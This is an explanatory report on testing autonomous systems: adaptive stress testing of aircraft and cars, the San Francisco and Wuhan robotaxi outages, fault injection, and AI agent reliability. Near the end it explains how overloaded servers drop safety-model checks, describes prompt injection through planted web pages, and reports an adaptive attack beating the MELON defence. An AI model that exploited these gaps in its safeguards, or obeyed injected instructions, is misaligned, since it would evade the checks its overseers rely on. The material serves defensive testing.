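The alternative is to train a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network receives the state of the simulation and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training procedure adjusts the network so that choices with higher total rewards become more likely. At first, testers had to train a new network for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced a network that covers a range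 of starts, with the car between 26 and 44 metres from a crossing and travelling at 8.3 to 14.0 metres per second. This network also keeps a memory of its earlier choices, so it no longer needs the simulator's internal state as input.

### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

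Lee and colleagues took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on US radar data, with starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and ran 2,000 rounds of tree search on each. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew before they received any advice. After that, the pilots followed the advice perfectly, with a five-second delay on the first instruction. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random simulation found none when given the same computing time.

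The 18% covers only encounters that began dangerously and in which the search then chose the worst plausible flying, so it doesn't measure the risk to a passenger. The useful results for engineers were the individual cases. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft toward the higher one.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating vertically. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real defects.

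Other near-collisions had no obvious fix. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated toward another just as they were about to pass. ACAS X could prevent these near-collisions by intervening earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights.

### Finding where a new version is worse

A system can be safer on average and still fail in situations that its predecessor handled. In about 75 million simulated encounters, the risk of a near-collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X. An engineer cannot tell from these averages which encounters ACAS X handles worse than TCAS.

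Differential adaptive stress testing searches for such encounters directly. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with the new system and the other with the old. The reward goes up when the new system fails or comes close to failing, and down when the old one does. As before, the reward is also higher for more likely disturbances.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. When the researchers reversed the search to look for failures of TCAS alone, they found 39. Several paths often came from the same encounter, so it is fairer to count encounters. Only ACAS X failed in 10 encounters, and only TCAS failed in 22. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a gap at least this large would arise by chance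 about one time in twenty. The averages are much stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

The differential search did explain some of the exceptions. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later than TCAS does. This delay avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The driving program kept a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone still on the pavement. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors.

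They compared tree search with a neural network in three scenarios. A score closer to zero means a likelier crash.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, network | Score, tree search | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
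| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs, but in the 4-metre scenario it needed 43%. Even that figure depends on multiplying the steps of an average tree search by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the 4-metre scenario took about 18,500 steps to reach a collision, while the network took 800,000. The network's better scores are firmer evidence in its favour, although part of that lead comes from tiny sensor errors that tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, tree search scored −71 in the 2-metre scenario, fairly close to the network's −62.

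The 4-metre scenario also exposed the weakness in the driving program. The pedestrian walked almost steadily into the road, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored her until she stepped off the pavement. Engineers can fix this by making the program track people before they reach the road. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian caused the crash by moving toward the car, so engineers had little to fix.

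### Avoiding useless and repeated crashes

A search that rewards any likely crash tends to find the same unavoidable crashes repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They counted a failure whenever the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures that the standard search found, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

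Their remedy, reward augmentation, adds another goal to the reward. One version gives a larger reward to failures whose paths are further from those of failures already found. Of the 25 failures found with this change, four involved a car braking too little for a pedestrian, six involved one car following the other too closely, and 15 were still caused by pedestrians.

Another version counts a crash only if the car behaved improperly beforehand. Corso and colleagues judged this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that derives safe distances from speed and braking. For a car with no reaction delay approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is v² / 2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking. At 11.1 metres per second with braking of 6.9 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 9 metres. A car behaves improperly if it is too close and doesn't respond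 as the rules require. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps.

However, a tester who excludes crashes that weren't the car's fault can miss useful ones. If a child runs into the road, the car may not be at fault under the rules, but driving more slowly past parked vehicles might still have saved the child. The distances also depend on the assumed reaction time. Corso and colleagues set it to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly, but a half-second delay would add more than five metres at this speed.

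### Estimating how often failures happen

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate the overall failure rate. Importance sampling does. The tester makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If p is the real probability of a run's disturbances and q is their probability in the altered simulation, then over n runs

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p/q over the runs that fail.

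Suppose a tester raises the probabilities of the camera failure and the running pedestrian from 0.01 to 0.5 each. The two now occur together in about 250 of 1,000 runs, and each of the resulting crashes counts for 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004. The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate for this kind of crash. Random simulation would need 10,000 runs on average to produce one such crash.

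The method works badly if the tester makes the wrong disturbances common. The simulated car can also crash after four small sensor errors, so its true failure rate is about 0.0017. A tester who doesn't know about these crashes and leaves the errors at their normal frequency will usually get an estimate near 0.0001 from 1,000 runs. That is about 17 times too low, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the results.

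Falsification has the simpler aim of finding any disturbances that make the system fail. A typical method measures how close each run comes to breaking a safety rule and searches for the smallest margin. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing as falsification that also maximises the probability of the failure. A falsification tool can correctly report that a car crashes if a pedestrian runs straight at it, however unlikely that is. If the tool finds no failure, one may still exist. Mathematical verification can prove that none exists, but usually only for a simplified model of the system.

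Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, compared ways of finding failures in software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure when a turn's length differed by more than 10 feet from the length its geometry required. Each method got 5,000 runs. Random simulation found 5 failures, an importance-sampling method found 24, and adaptive stress testing found 4,394. Routes drawn from an airline navigation database, the developers' usual source of tests, produced none.

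The five failures from random simulation give a better estimate of the software's failure rate than the 4,394 failures, which would put it at 88%. The better estimate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.23%, if real flight plans resemble the simulated ones. The 4,394 failures are also not evidence of thousands of defects, because many involved two identical waypoints in a row and some differed only in small details.

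### Generated traffic and AI agents

The pedestrians in these early experiments were moving points, but many newer driving programs work from camera images and need realistic scenes. Testers now generate realistic traffic with models trained on recorded driving. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible movements for all the vehicles remain. The tester can guide one vehicle toward a sudden lane change or hard braking while the model keeps the rest of the traffic realistic. These scenarios exposed failures that standard benchmarks had missed. The repeated steps take a lot of computing, so *RiskFlow* (2026) generates a scenario in one step.

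Developers can also train their systems on the failures they find. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports an experiment with two driving programs, each trained further on 50 generated scenes. In a simulated crash test, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one program and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. That is a large improvement from so few examples, but both programs still crashed in more than a tenth of the tests.

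Testing AI agents requires a different kind of search, because nobody has a reliable probability for every message a customer might write. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) looks for requests close to the limits of an agent's rules. For example, if a bank's agent is allowed to raise a customer's cash limit only after she correctly gives two of four personal details, a useful test is one where she gives only one.

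The method first collects the rules that appear in the agent's replies during conversation. It then combines each rule with an instruction for changing the test, such as leaving out a required detail. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions made 11,466 combinations, but a run could try only 400. The search chose rules unlike those it had already tested, and favoured instructions that had previously produced usable tests and failures.

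Lin and colleagues planted eight faults in an airline agent's rules and eight in a retail agent's. Their tests detected all eight airline faults and four retail faults, while an earlier method, AgentEval, detected five airline faults and two retail faults. However, AgentEval had fewer than a third as many tests, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better tests. Another language model marked each test as passed or failed, and some tests required behavior that the agent's rules did not.

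Testers looking for language-model failures also have to choose between finding more failures and finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, ran more than a million tests on applications such as in-car navigation. Guided search found substantially more failures than random search in nearly every set-up. When they also rewarded variety, the search found fewer failures but more types, much as Corso and colleagues had found with cars. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to divide tests between known weak spots and unexplored topics. Attackers can use similar searches to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. When testers have no idea where the failures are, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly, because the hardest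 tasks don't always expose failures.

### What the simulator leaves out

The result of a search depends on the probabilities the tester assumed. If the camera failure and the running pedestrian each had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, they would coincide with probability 0.0025, and this crash would be more likely than the one after four small errors. The two might also have a common cause, such as a sudden downpour that blinds the camera and makes the pedestrian run. They could then coincide almost as often as either happens alone. With the original probabilities of 0.01, that is up to 100 times more often than if they were independent.

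Such numbers are hard to check. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues assumed that pedestrians keep a steady course on average, whatever the car does, but note that real people may respond to it. Lee and colleagues left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic, so they consider sudden manoeuvres toward another aircraft even rarer in practice than in their model. They also simulated sensors without noise, which could hide failures that occur in real aircraft.

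To save time, testers often use a quick model to predict where a system will fail, but the prediction can be wrong. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that compares the predicted failure probability with the test results and corrects the model as testing proceeds. This brings the prediction closer to the tested system's behavior, but it can't correct errors in the test environment.

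Engineers can check a failure found in simulation by reproducing it on a test track or asking the system's developers, as Lee and colleagues did. These checks don't reveal failures that the simulator can't produce. If the traffic lights in a simulated city always work, for example, a search won't show how a fleet of driverless taxis behaves when the power goes out.

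## What happens when power, networks or tools fail, and how is that tested?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross intersections without working lights, and usually did. But they also relied on remote assistance, in which human staff answer a vehicle's requests for help, and that evening the staff could not keep up.

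### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in turn. Sometimes a car also sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a January 30, 2026 filing that the answer usually comes promptly.

The problem took hours to develop. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and at first Waymo's cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 PM Waymo started calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling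 of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM, but the mayor kept texting about its cars over the next three hours.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo reported to the Commission, and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

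None of these figures measures how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a lane for 40 minutes and then drove away would count among the 96%. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the total could be far higher. The blackout would barely affect an annual average. Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so even if every stop had disrupted a different ride, that would be about one ride in 8,800.

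According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a public hearing on March 2, 2026, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which matches Waymo's figures, because 63 is about 4% of 1,593. The SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as vehicles.

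Emergency staff also had trouble reaching the company. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with it, while calls to 911 rose by 40%, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company review of hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Much of that rise probably came from the blackout itself, so the time dispatchers spent on the phone to Waymo is a clearer sign of the harm the cars did. San Francisco's public transport also cut service that day, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, but a train that stops running doesn't usually block an ambulance.

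Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so managers can act sooner. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the hearing, Waymo added that it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would add more.

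### How a small excess becomes a long wait

Requests for remote assistance queue up when they arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 90 arrive (these numbers are invented, and probably larger than Waymo's were). The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after 30 minutes 300 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 300 / 80 = 3.75 minutes.

In general, if requests arrive at rate λ and staff answer them at rate μ, and λ is larger than μ, the wait after t minutes is

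wait = (λ − μ) × t / μ.

After 16 minutes, the wait in this example exceeds two minutes. Every car that then asks for confirmation stops long enough to count in Waymo's filing, even though the staff are working at full speed and have only about a ninth less capacity than they need.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall back to 60 a minute, the staff clear 20 waiting requests each minute and catch up in another 15 minutes. If Waymo marks the area as blacked out and this halves requests from the original 90 a minute to 45, the queue clears in under nine minutes. Reducing the number of requests can therefore help more than hiring a few extra people, and it works immediately.

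A real queue eventually stops growing, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet is stopped in the street.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages in effect tested the procedure, but only at a load the staff could handle. To find where such a system fails, testers have to keep increasing the load until answers slow down. The result goes out of date as the fleet grows. Waymo had over 2,500 vehicles around the time of the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), and GSMinfo now puts the number at over 4,000.

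### When a safe stop isn't safe

The blackout was a common-cause failure, and calculations that treat failures as independent can be badly wrong about such events.

Suppose a company employs 25 people to help 800 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. On average, eight cars need help at once. If they need it independently, 25 people are almost always enough, because the probability that more than 25 cars need help at once is less than one in a million. But if a blackout makes 30% of the cars need help, 240 cars compete for the same 25 people.

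Backups have the same weakness. If two power supplies fail independently, each in one year out of 100, both fail in one year out of 10,000. If a tenth of the failures come from something that hits both, such as a flood in the room they share, both fail in about one year out of 1,000. A third supply in the same room would hardly reduce that risk.

A failure that affects many systems at once also changes what counts as a safe stop, the state a system enters when it cannot continue (for vehicles, engineers call this the minimal risk condition). One car that stops with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, but other drivers can go around it. GSMinfo describes six Waymos blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more closing a road at Alamo Square. Waiting may have been a defensible choice for each car, but together they closed roads that ambulances and fire engines needed.

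A company could let its cars cross dark intersections without confirmation, but this would make some crossings more dangerous. If confirmation prevents one crash in 100,000 crossings, doing without it for 7,000 crossings adds 0.07 crashes on average. The company has to weigh that risk against at least some of those 53 hours of standing cars and the delayed ambulance. Crossing might still be better, but that depends on a crash rate that someone has to measure. Cars could also pull over to the kerb while they wait, or leave the area as soon as the first signals fail. Leaving early would have been possible in San Francisco, where the signals began to fail about five hours before the surge in requests.

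An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads, power and mobile networks at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis can handle one. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup team would have helped in December only if it had enough people to handle the surge and did not depend on the same power and network as the main team.

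The changes made after December do not cover every event that can stop many cars at once. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes how some cars in San Francisco ran out of power on July 4, 2026, and had to be towed. They had drained their batteries sitting in the same traffic jam, and the traffic lights were not the problem.

### The Wuhan stoppage

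A robotaxi fleet can also stop when the city around it is working normally. On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on roads across Wuhan. The first cars stalled at 8:57 PM, and there were some minor collisions, according to Caixin Global (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The police reported no injuries.

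The stops put passengers in danger because some cars halted on elevated roads with fast traffic. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out, GDN Online reported. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to AP. A woman quoted in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* waited an hour and a half for a specialist, who never arrived, before traffic police rescued her.

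| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of city power | "System failure", according to police |
| Scale | 1,593 stops by up to 829 cars | At least 100 cars |
| Could the cars still drive? | Usually, once they had an answer | Many could not move |
| What ran short | Remote staff and the emergency hotline | Customer service and staff on the road |

The two failures call for different tests. In San Francisco the cars kept working but made too many requests for human help, so a test has to raise the number of requests. In Wuhan the police blamed a system failure without elaborating. If the cause was a shared server or a software update, the test would cut off that server or load a faulty update onto a few cars, then check whether the cars can still reach the side of the road.

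Neither company had enough staff to help everyone at once. An analyst quoted in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* sees the Wuhan outage as a test of the whole operation and calls for stronger backup systems. That seems right, because even a perfect driving program would strand passengers if it lost a service it needs and nobody answered their calls.

Chinese regulators responded more firmly than California's. They stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause followed Baidu's outage but also applied to its competitors Pony AI and WeRide.

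### How fault injection works

Engineers can find some of these weaknesses earlier through fault injection. A robotaxi company could prepare for a blackout as follows.

Engineers start by stating normal behavior in numbers, for example that remote staff answer 99% of requests within ten seconds and that no car blocks a lane for more than a minute. Without this baseline, people tend to argue afterwards about whether the test went well. The engineers also write down what they expect to happen, such as that staff will still answer in under 30 seconds even if every signal in a district goes dark.

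Next they choose a fault, such as a complete failure, a slow connection or wrong data. A slow connection can do more harm than a failed one. If a server fails, the car's software usually notices within seconds and switches to a backup, but if the server takes 20 seconds to answer each message, the software may keep waiting. Wrong data can be worse still, because a car that receives an old map of road closures gets no error message.

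The engineers limit the possible damage by running the test first in a simulator, then on a closed track, and then perhaps with a few cars on quiet streets at night. Before they begin, they agree on a rule for stopping, such as ending the test if any car blocks a lane for two minutes, and make sure they can stop the test without relying on the part they are about to break.

Then they inject the fault and observe the recovery. Useful measurements are how long staff took to notice, how long the queue became, how long the service took to return to normal, and which problems remained afterwards. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. A company could set a ten-minute target for suspending service and practise until it meets it. It should also check that the last car is off the road, because suspending new rides doesn't remove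 the cars already in traffic.

Keeping a test small to limit the damage makes overload harder to find. Ten cars on a quiet street will never overwhelm a team that normally serves 800, so the test would pass without revealing anything about the queue. The engineers can reduce the staff in proportion, with one person for 32 cars instead of 25 people for 800, or they can send the full team many simulated requests at once. Simulated requests are probably the better choice because they put nobody at risk, although the staff may work faster when they know it is an exercise.

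### Outage exercises at Netflix and Google

Internet companies made this kind of testing routine. In 2010 Netflix, which was moving its video service to computers rented from Amazon, built Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Because any server could shut down on any weekday, programmers had to write software that kept working without it. Netflix measured normal behavior by how many people successfully started a video each second, which follows a similar pattern each week. Whatever the state of the servers, a drop in that number during a test meant customers were having problems.

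Chaos Monkey tested the loss of single servers, but not the loss of a system they all shared. On Christmas Eve 2012, Amazon's system for distributing traffic among servers failed in one region, and many Netflix customers could not watch anything for hours. Netflix then prepared to run its service from several regions and began exercises, called Chaos Kong, that moved all traffic out of one of them. When Amazon's Virginia region had a serious outage in September 2015, Netflix shifted its customers elsewhere and had only a short disruption. Netflix had practised almost exactly this failure, although one good result doesn't prove that the exercises caused it.

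Google's exercises, which started in 2006, test the staff as well as the machines. For several days the company pretends that a disaster, such as an earthquake, has cut off its headquarters or a data centre, and employees elsewhere have to keep the services running. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described some of the results in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). In one exercise, too many people dialled into the emergency conference line. In another, a data centre on backup generators needed more diesel and the staff did not know who could approve the purchase, a problem that testing the generators alone would not have found. Such exercises can also expose an overloaded hotline, like the one in San Francisco.

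These methods suit a video service better than a taxi fleet. If Netflix breaks its own service for a minute, some customers have to press play again. A car company cannot disable the brakes of random cars in traffic, but it can cut off a data centre, a support office or a phone line on a day it chooses, as long as the cars have a tested way to get off the road.

Software companies now also buy programs that simulate network problems and other disasters, and corporate officers report rising demand for them, according to The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator*. Reported demand is not evidence that the tests work, but automated testing of this kind may become more important because AI tools produce code faster than people can think of ways for it to fail.

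### Lost links and lost power

Drone operators have to plan for a lost link, when the radio connection between pilot and aircraft fails. Many drones then climb to a set height, fly home and land. Testers can switch off the controller and check that the drone reacts within the intended time. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has a command that simulates the failure of a chosen sensor. Testers can use it to make satellite positioning stop, freeze or send wrong values.

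Faults need to be tested in combination as well as one at a time, because the recovery plan for one fault may depend on the part that fails next. A drone that loses its radio link needs a position fix to fly home. If the interference that cut the link also blocks satellite positioning, the drone has to land or descend where it is, which may be over a road.

Wind can also stop a drone from getting home after it loses its link. Suppose a drone that flies at 15 metres per second loses its link 3 kilometres from home. In still air it returns in 200 seconds. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, its ground speed drops to 5 metres per second and the trip takes 600 seconds, so a battery with five minutes left runs out halfway. A lost-link test on a calm day would not have shown this failure.

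Flying home can also be dangerous when many aircraft do it at once, even if it is a safe fallback for one. If a hundred delivery drones lose the same network and all climb to the same height before flying to the same depot, they may collide above it. The operator can assign the drones different heights and landing places, and test the plan in simulation first.

Cutting a robot's power can be either the safest response or a hazard. Industrial standards distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An immediate stop is right if a person's hand is in the way, but an arm that holds a heavy part by suction may drop it. A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, so it needs to sit or kneel before they shut off. Testers should therefore cut the power during the most awkward movement, with the heaviest load the robot is allowed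 to carry.

Medical devices have been tested for such failures for longer, and under stricter rules. The international standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, requires devices to remain acceptably safe when any single fault occurs. The standard for intensive-care ventilators requires an internal power source that lasts at least 30 minutes. A tester unplugs a running ventilator, checks that it keeps delivering air, and times how long the battery lasts and how early the alarm warns the nurses. To learn how the ventilator would perform on a ward, the tester should also use an old battery, because a new, fully charged one gives a best-case result.

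Restoring the power is a separate test, because a drug pump that handled the outage correctly could still restart at its factory setting and give a patient the wrong dose. The single-fault rule also does little to cover failures with a common cause. A hospital's fifty ventilators could each pass the test, but their batteries will all run down together if the building's generator doesn't start during an outage.

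### When an AI agent's tools fail

An AI agent depends on services such as a booking database, a payment system or a search engine. When one of them fails, the agent has to decide whether to retry, use an alternative or stop. To test this, a tester can put a small program between the agent and the service, which lets most calls through and changes the answers to the rest.

| Fault | How the tester injects it | What the agent should do |
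|---|---|---|
| Missing confirmation | Carry out a refund but withhold the reply | Check the account before trying again |
| Too many requests | Refuse every call for 30 seconds | Wait, then retry a limited number of times |
| Incomplete data | Return 50 of 80 orders without a warning | Compare the number received with the total |
| Old data | Return yesterday's copy of a booking | Check the date before making changes |
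| Changed format | Rename the field "price" to "amount" | Stop and report it if the meaning is unclear |

A missing confirmation is probably the most expensive of these failures. Suppose 2% of refund requests get no reply, and in half of those cases the payment has already gone through. An agent that always tries again will pay 1% of customers twice, or 1,000 in every 100,000. A common remedy is to attach a unique number to each refund, so that the payment system carries it out only once however often the request arrives. This prevents double payment even if the agent makes a poor decision, so it is usually a better fix than giving the agent a new instruction.

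Retries can also make an outage worse. If the agent, the program around it and the network library underneath each try a failed call three times, one request can turn into 27 calls. A service that was slightly overloaded then receives many times its normal traffic. Engineers limit the total number of retries and add random delays between them so that thousands of agents don't all try again in the same second.

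*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with timeouts, refused calls, partial replies and changed data formats. Over 1,280 runs, the most damaging fault was having calls refused because the agent had made too many requests. Both models are old, so the ranking of faults is more useful than the success rates. In ComtradeBench, GPT-4o often gave up after a mislabelled error, while a Princeton study found that agents cope fairly well with tool faults and less well with reworded instructions. These findings are compatible, because an agent can recognise a fault from a clear error message but not from a misleading one.

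A second tool is a good backup for the first only if the two don't depend on the same supplier. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude became unavailable to many users. A firm that planned to switch its agents from one to the other could have lost both. Testers have to block the shared supplier, rather than one model at a time, to find such dependencies.

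### Safeguards under overload

Many applications use a second, smaller model to check users' requests and the main model's replies for dangerous content. This model also needs computing power, which is most likely to run short when the service is busiest. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B NIM Performance* reports that the time one such model took to begin answering rose with load as follows.

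| Requests handled at once | Time until the answer begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 milliseconds |
| 100 | 179 milliseconds |
| 250 | 983 milliseconds |

As requests rose from 100 to 250, the delay grew more than fivefold, while the work completed each second fell by about 6%. The model had already reached its limit, so additional requests only lengthened the wait. An application that allows half a second for each check would have no trouble at 100 requests, but at 250 the typical check would come too late.

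In a load test with 64 simultaneous users and the standard method of clearing memory, a server running SGLang, open-source software for running language models, dropped 18.38% of safety checks. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) reports this figure from Project Iris, which the SGLang team and the AI company Reflection AI published through the research group LMSYS on November 30, 2026. One plausible explanation is that the server deleted data to make room for new requests before the safety check had used it. When the server protected this memory, it produced 59.95 million tokens (pieces of words) in six hours without missing a check.

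The comparison is strong evidence that a server's memory management can disable a safeguard even when nobody has changed it. It is weaker evidence about other systems, because the developers tested their own software and the share of dropped checks will depend on the hardware and traffic. The clean run also doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If there was one check for every 500 tokens, the six hours included about 120,000 checks, and by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 40,000.

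Checking both the request and the reply gives less protection under overload than it seems to, because a server drops checks when it is busy and is likely to drop both together. If it dropped 18.38% of each kind independently, both checks would be missing in 3.4% of exchanges. In the worst case, where the drops always coincide, both would be missing in 18.38%.

The damage then depends on what the application does when a check is missing. If it sends the reply anyway (failing open), users may receive dangerous content. Suppose the safety model normally misses 5% of dangerous replies. With 18.38% of the checks missing at random, about 22% get through. If the application instead blocks every unchecked reply (failing closed), nearly a fifth of its replies never arrive. AI in Testing Daily recommends confirming that an application stops safely when a check times out. That is sensible for a chatbot,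 but Waymo's cars blocked streets when they failed closed by waiting for confirmation.

Turning some users away early often works better than either. Suppose a safety model can complete 80 checks a second, 90 arrive, and the application waits at most two seconds for each. The queue grows by ten a second, so after 16 seconds every new check takes longer than two seconds. If the model keeps working through the queue in order, it spends all its time on checks that have already timed out, so an overload of one eighth disables the safeguard completely. If the application instead refuses ten users a second from the start, the other 80 get their answers on time, and every answer has been checked.

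To find the traffic level at which a service starts skipping safety checks, testers can gradually raise traffic past the safety model's capacity and count missed checks separately from slow or failed replies. If replies stay fast throughout the test, the service may have stopped checking them.

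## How are systems tested against malicious people?

Unlike faults, which hit the strong and weak parts of a system alike, an attacker looks for the weakest part and tries again after each failure. A major threat to AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then obey them as if they came from its user. In its July 2026 report on tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that one planted web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

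### Describing the attacker

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so testers start with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Calling a system secure has no definite meaning without a threat model, just as calling something the worst case has no definite meaning without a stated set of conditions.

| | Robotaxi | Email assistant |
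|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the car stop and block the road | Make the assistant forward private messages |
| Access | Can walk up to the car | Can send the user emails |
| Knowledge | Has watched how such cars behave | Knows which assistant the user has |
| Budget | A few dollars and one evening | 1,000 emails |

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. This took no technical skill, because the cars' own safety response made them stop, and a security team that tested only against hackers would have missed this attack. Testers can simulate it on a closed track by having staff obstruct the sensors and timing how long the car blocks the lane. A car that kept driving with obstructed sensors would be more dangerous than one that stopped, so the best fix may be to get someone to the car faster.

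Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection that depends on a hidden check. Their attack program succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the check and 95% of the time when given full details of how MELON worked. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and are hard to replace afterwards.

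### A red-team exercise from scope to retest

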